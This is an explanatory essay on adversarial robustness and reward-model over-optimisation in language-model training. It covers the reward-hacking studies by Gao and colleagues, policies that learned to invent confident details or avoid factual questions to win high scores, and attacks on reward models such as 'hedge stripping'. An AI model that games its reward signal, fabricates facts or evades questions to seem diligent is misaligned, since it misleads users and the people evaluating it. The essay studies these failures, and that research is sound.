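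A security company gave researchers data from its detector of phishing sites, which are fake pages that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers closely examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had been in use for decades.

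This evidence could miss successful attacks. They may leave no trace in a public database, and a page optimized by a calculated search would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would not appear among the doubtful pages. The researchers acknowledge this gap, answering "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

The economics nevertheless make their conclusion plausible. An attack is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to gain more than it costs and has no cheaper method that works as well. Graham-Cumming needed 10,000 messages to beat one person's filter. At that rate, a spammer with a million addresses would have to send ten billion messages just to learn the right words, whereas ordinary spam takes one message per address. In *interesting paper* (2008), Mason discussed a new attack that could make a well-known filter useless if the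 attacker controlled 1 per cent of its training mail. He said it was very similar to one published in 2004, which he had not seen spammers use.

Limited access also hinders attackers. Most cannot read a commercial model's weights or query it thousands of times unnoticed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detection software, and recommends worrying about simple changes that attackers can make without knowing the model.

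Attackers also have very little to gain from putting adversarial stickers on stop signs. A vandal who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it, which takes no computing and hides the sign from human drivers too. Even a sticker that makes a driverless car misread the sign may not cause a crash, because the car has other sensors for detecting traffic and pedestrians, and its map may show the junction.

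The effort an attack takes can change, however, now that a language model can easily write code that triggers a compiler bug. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of that effort. In a 2021 contest to get fake pages past a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its answer first and the winners submitted theirs last. Both teams relied on their own expertise. A program that readily supplied such expertise could make some attacks worthwhile that now take too much effort.

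### Safety is not understanding

Someone can accept all the points about cost and access and still believe that the sign-recognition network lacks understanding. How rarely people attack a model depends on the attackers, so it cannot be evidence of what the model understands. If a criminal offered a large reward for hiding stop signs, attacks would become common, but the software in the cars would not change.

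This reply is correct, but it does not undermine the crash figures, which depend on how the cars drive as well as on other people's motives. A system that drove badly could not have achieved those figures on busy streets. They are good evidence that the cars drive reliably where they operate but, like the filter's 99.8 per cent, they do not show what that success is based on. A single well-explained failure beside a school bus can be better evidence of this than another million miles without incident.

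## A learned model of human preferences under optimisation

Few outsiders attack sign-recognition systems, but developers of language models routinely use a training process that finds errors in their own systems. They train one model to score answers, then adjust another model until its answers score highly. This process favours any answer with a high score, whether or not the answer deserves it.

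The scoring model is a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements to score how good an output is. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Training adjusts the scores $r$ to predict these choices, usually with the formula

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

An answer that scores two points more than another should therefore win about 88 per cent of comparisons.

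The model that writes the answers is called the *policy*. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Over-optimisation*, or "reward hacking", occurs when the score keeps rising but the true quality of the answers levels off or falls.

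### How a rare bad answer wins

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model also responds to an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Quality makes up 60 per cent of the reward and the irrelevant feature 40 per cent, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, with the highest going to the worst answer.

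Someone who tested this reward model on typical answers might not notice its error, because it ranks the first two correctly and the third is rare. Suppose the policy originally gives the three answers 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the time. A common form of reinforcement learning multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

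| Strength of optimisation | Share of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.75 |
| $\lambda = 0.02$ | 5% | 0.87 |
| $\lambda = 0.005$ | 52% | 0.64 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.40 |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its one serious error hardly matters at first because it is rare. Mild optimisation improves the answers, mostly by removing the mediocre one, but stronger optimisation makes the serious error common.

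### The best of 200 billion answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected answers by the smaller models' scores and checked how the large model scored them.

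They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which is a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the policy would originally have written. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on the number of answers, and equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If $d$ is its square root, the true quality of the chosen answer is approximately

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where zero is the average quality of an answer that nobody selected. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down again. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the peak is at $d = 5$ and the return to zero is at $d = 10$.

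| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.54 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
| $7 \times 10^{43}$ | 10 | 0 |

With these values, nobody could sample enough answers to do any harm. With real reward models, the harm can begin after far fewer answers. In the experiments, which sampled up to 60,000 answers, true quality rose and then fell, and $\beta$ was larger for smaller reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

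Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, but it took a much larger $d$ to improve the answers or make them worse. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early.

The study's main weakness is that it used a reward model in place of people. The smaller models had the same basic design, so they may have shared some of its errors. The study also leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. That difference appeared in an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, in which a robotic hand trained on human judgements learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

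### Noise alone does not make quality fall

A reward model can be imprecise without ever leading a search astray. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no choices. Random error does change choices, but it need not make more searching harmful. Suppose that a score $\hat X$ is the sum of the true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$, that both follow bell curves, and that both average zero. Then

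$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, but it is still a better choice than one that scores 3, whose expected quality is 1.5. Similarly, an applicant hired for giving the best interview usually turns out less good than the interview suggested, but interviewing more people still helps the employer.

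Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must explain the fall in quality, and they mainly blame answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra words stop helping. They acknowledge that random errors could also be responsible if they don't follow these assumptions, for instance if they are occasionally enormous.

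The shape of the curve is therefore evidence about the kind of error a reward model makes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues showing that quality can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A fall suggests that the reward model's errors are concentrated in the answers the search favours.

The reward model for images in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tended to give higher scores to pictures with people in them, so the image generator sometimes added people nobody had asked for. The generator also drifted towards an anime style when the request didn't specify a realistic one. Many people do like pictures of people, so the reward model had learned something true about preferences in general, but not that someone who asks for an empty beach doesn't want people in the picture.

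### Paying for confident details

Over-optimisation persists in newer models. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies from three model families. They found that true quality levelled off and that 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in score had no matching gain in quality.

The two reward models were equally accurate, but the policies trained on them developed different faults. Neither reward model could check facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific answers, and in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, policies trained on it invented details about things that do not exist. The other gave high scores to answers that appeared diligent, and policies trained on it avoided answering 67 to 98 per cent of factual questions.

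These failures are better evidence about the reward models than a single strange answer found after billions of tries would be, because they arose during ordinary training and appeared in most tests, and because each reward model's known preference explains them. Anyone who understands what people want from an answer knows that people do not want invented facts.

Reward models may give high scores to confident, detailed falsehoods partly because they can't look up facts. A teacher marking history essays without a library might do the same, even if she cares about accuracy. Giving a reward model a way to look up facts would test this explanation. If it then stopped rewarding the falsehoods, it would have lacked information rather than an understanding of what people want. If it still rewarded them, a lack of information would not explain the error.

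*HARVE* (2026) describes a test that doesn't depend on looking anything up. Eight public reward models had to choose between a good answer and one built to exploit their weaknesses. On average, they chose the good answer 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One model chose it only 21.4 per cent of the time against an attack called "hedge stripping". The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

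Over-optimisation also occurs when people write the scoring rules, so mistakes in learning preferences from examples are not its only cause. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy learned to answer medical questions using a reward based on a checklist of criteria that people chose. Its score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while its checklist score kept rising, reaching 72 per cent.

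ChatGPT developed a harmless version of the problem. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. A reward signal for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of the responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", and the habit spread to other personalities during training. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. No attacker was involved, so the rarity of attackers would not have prevented the problem.

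### Yudkowsky and Christiano on irregularities

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange between two researchers who disagree about whether better training can remove these errors or a strong enough search will always find more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, expects "weird squiggles" in any function that a model learns by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. He means inputs that look typical of the training data but get the wrong answer. He thinks a powerful intelligence will be able to find them, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power will remove them all.

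Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human comparisons, replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and so more data, to correctly classify every perturbed version of a natural image than to classify most of them. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Their claims are partly compatible. Christiano was talking about perturbations of natural images, which stay close to the training data, while Yudkowsky was talking about anything a powerful search might find. A network could resist every small change to a photograph and still give a high score to a very strange plan.

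Christiano's side can point to several later results. Perturbations that fool adversarially trained image classifiers often change what people see too, so Davis tentatively suggested that the squiggles may be removable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model also over-optimised, but that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

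Updating the reward during training also seems to help. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), policies for counselling and creative writing improved for much longer, and reached a higher peak, with penalties that changed during training than with the reward model alone. Gao and colleagues used their formula and some simplifying assumptions to calculate that training a new reward model on fresh human judgements $k$ times during reinforcement learning should add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final quality, but they did not test this.

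Yudkowsky's side can reply that all of this only delays the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. KataGo also remained vulnerable to new ring attacks after repeated training against them.

### How much do more comparisons help?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer evidence that both sides can use. They proved that, in a simplified model, no method of choosing answers can improve true quality by more than

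$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{d^2,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $M$ is the number of human comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. For a small $d$, this limit rises in proportion to $d$, like the first part of Gao and colleagues' formula. But once $d^2$ exceeds the logarithm, further searching can't raise the limit, and only more comparisons can.

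They tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for people and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak in true quality grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$. More data helps, as Christiano expected, but very slowly. If the peak were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent, and doubling the peak reached with 300,000 would take about $8 \times 10^{21}$ comparisons.

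The exact law behind these numbers is somewhat uncertain. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted the results almost as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and under the $\ln M$ law the same increase in data would nearly double the peak. For the larger reward models, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better.

The theorem also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody has compared. A person who understands why one answer is better than another can apply the reason to new answers, so the theorem can't show that a system with this kind of understanding would face the same limit. The experiment is more relevant because real reward models had to judge answers to new questions, and they still improved slowly.

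Aouad and colleagues also collected all the comparisons before the search began, so their results don't test the adversarial training that Christiano proposed.

Adversarial training is harder to apply to human values than to photographs. According to a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, it requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each altered input. Engineers can assume that a tiny change to a photograph leaves its label the same. Nobody has such a rule for plans that could change the world, and there the "attacker" might be a very capable AI that can consider any plan. People could judge each plan, but that would be slow, and they can be misled too.

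On present evidence, Christiano seems closer to the truth about small perturbations and moderate searches. Yudkowsky's prediction about a much more powerful search is largely untested, but more data helps only slowly, which is some reason to take his prediction seriously.

### Values that guide the search

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that this debate starts from a bad design. If an AI's only aim is to find plans that a scoring system rates highly, it will look for the scoring system's errors. Turner doubts that anyone can build a scoring system that withstands this, and he thinks designers should avoid needing one.

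He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about her opinion of how hard he works. At first, both versions of him behave the same way. As they become cleverer, the boy who cares about her opinion discovers that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates any plan that involves the teacher too highly, so he spends more time with the teacher and less on his homework. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such mistakes.

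Turner concludes that an agent's values guide its search rather than being its target, so they don't have to give the right answer on every possible input. Someone who loves sweets makes thousands of small decisions that lead her to sweets, and she would still love them if a few of those habits disappeared. But a search for whatever most excited the relevant part of her brain would probably find some bizarre stimulus instead of a life full of sweets. Because she can think about her own thinking, she also has a reason to avoid anything that would fool her like this.

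Critics reply that the mother still has to instil the right value. Her son might come to value difficulty instead, and take harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, engineers who want an AI to make diamonds might reward it for making pretty, transparent stones, and end up with a world full of quartz. The AI has made no mistake by its own standards, but to the engineers the result looks just like an exploited error in a scoring system.

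The critics also doubt that the search leaves the value unchanged. Suppose an AI that really values diamonds finds a cheaper way to make them, which leaves some impurities. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. If it looks for every possible saving, it will keep moving towards the cases where its idea of a diamond is least reliable.

Turner accepts that a powerful agent with the wrong values would be disastrous, but he claims that values can be imperfect in many ways without being wrong in this sense. This is plausible, since people's values are imperfect and most people don't spend their lives looking for ways to fool themselves. But the claim leaves open how to tell a harmless imperfection from a disastrous one.

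His argument also gives little reassurance about the failures that researchers have measured. It concerns what an agent aims at after training, whereas over-optimisation happens during training or when a program picks the best of many answers. The policies that invented facts did not need to aim for high scores, because training strengthened whatever behaviour had scored well. This produced a habit of inventing facts, which may remain when the reward model is no longer in use.

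### Do sound moral answers show an understanding of values?

When asked whether to return a lost wallet, a modern chatbot will usually give a sensible answer with sensible reasons. Some people take such answers as evidence that language models understand human values. Davis presents both sides of this debate in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir.

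When Simplicia says that training chatbots to be helpful and honest seems to be working, Doomimir replies that of course it seems to, because the system has been "optimized for seeming-good-to-you". If training rewards answers that people approve of, the model will probably give such answers whether or not it understands why they are good, so they are weak evidence that it does.

Simplicia's best reply is that most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict human writing, and that the later training on human approval only steers it. Developers also usually limit how far that later training moves the model from its original behaviour. She accepts that an unlimited search for human approval would be terrifying, but denies that developers do this.

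In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis discusses an early worry in AI safety that programmers would leave out a single vital part of human values. An AI without anything like boredom, for example, might fill the universe with copies of one perfect experience. Learned models don't seem to leave things out in this way, since image generators draw faces with nostrils although nobody wrote a rule about nostrils. Davis thinks this failure has become less likely, but that learned values may still go wrong on inputs unlike the training data.

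Evaluators could learn more from a model's moral answers by varying the questions, as Harding and Sharadin recommend for arithmetic. Suppose a friend asks whether she may serve a dish to her guests. The advice should change if a guest is allergic to an ingredient, but not if the friend has a different name. A model that had only learned which phrases people like would probably get some of these variations wrong. Consistent success on many new cases would be good evidence that the model understands the values involved, at least in ordinary situations.

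It would be much weaker evidence that the model *shares* those values. A con artist may understand very well what his victims care about without sharing it. Much of Doomimir's pessimism is about what the system will aim for, so he could accept that a model understands human values and still be just as worried.

### Good enough to choose with, but not to maximise

The two characters also disagree about how exact an AI's values have to be. Doomimir supposes that a good future requires getting 100 yes-or-no details right, which random guessing would do about once in $10^{30}$ tries. He compares current methods to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays by imitating the surviving ones. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if a plausible reconstruction were not exactly right.

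How well a learned model of human preferences works depends on how people use it. A man who has known his wife for 30 years might order for her in restaurants and nearly always pick something she enjoys. When he is wrong, he can see why afterwards. Most people would say he understands her taste in food. Now suppose a machine can produce any edible substance, and a program searches all of them for the one he would predict she likes best. The result might be revolting, even though it combines every feature he associates with her favourite dishes.

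That failure wouldn't show that he had never understood her taste. Nobody understands her taste better than she does, yet she might do no better if the program searched for the dish that *she* predicted she would like best. So premise 2, that anyone who understood the task would get this input right, is false for inputs found by such a powerful search. He understands her taste well enough to choose for her from a menu, but not precisely enough for anyone to find her a good dish by maximising his predictions.

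It would be different if he ordered her the fish whenever the menu described it at length. That mistake would be easy to find without a special search, and it would suggest that he was responding to the menu instead of her taste. The reward model that gave high scores to confidently stated fabrications is closer to this case, unless being able to check facts would have corrected its scores.

How much optimisation a reward model withstands before true quality falls is therefore better evidence of its understanding than the fact that quality eventually falls. If quality falls after choosing the highest-scoring of ten ordinary answers, the reward model has probably misunderstood something important. If it falls only after choosing from 200 billion, the reward model may understand preferences about as well as a person does, though a developer would still be unwise to use a more powerful search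 to maximise its scores.
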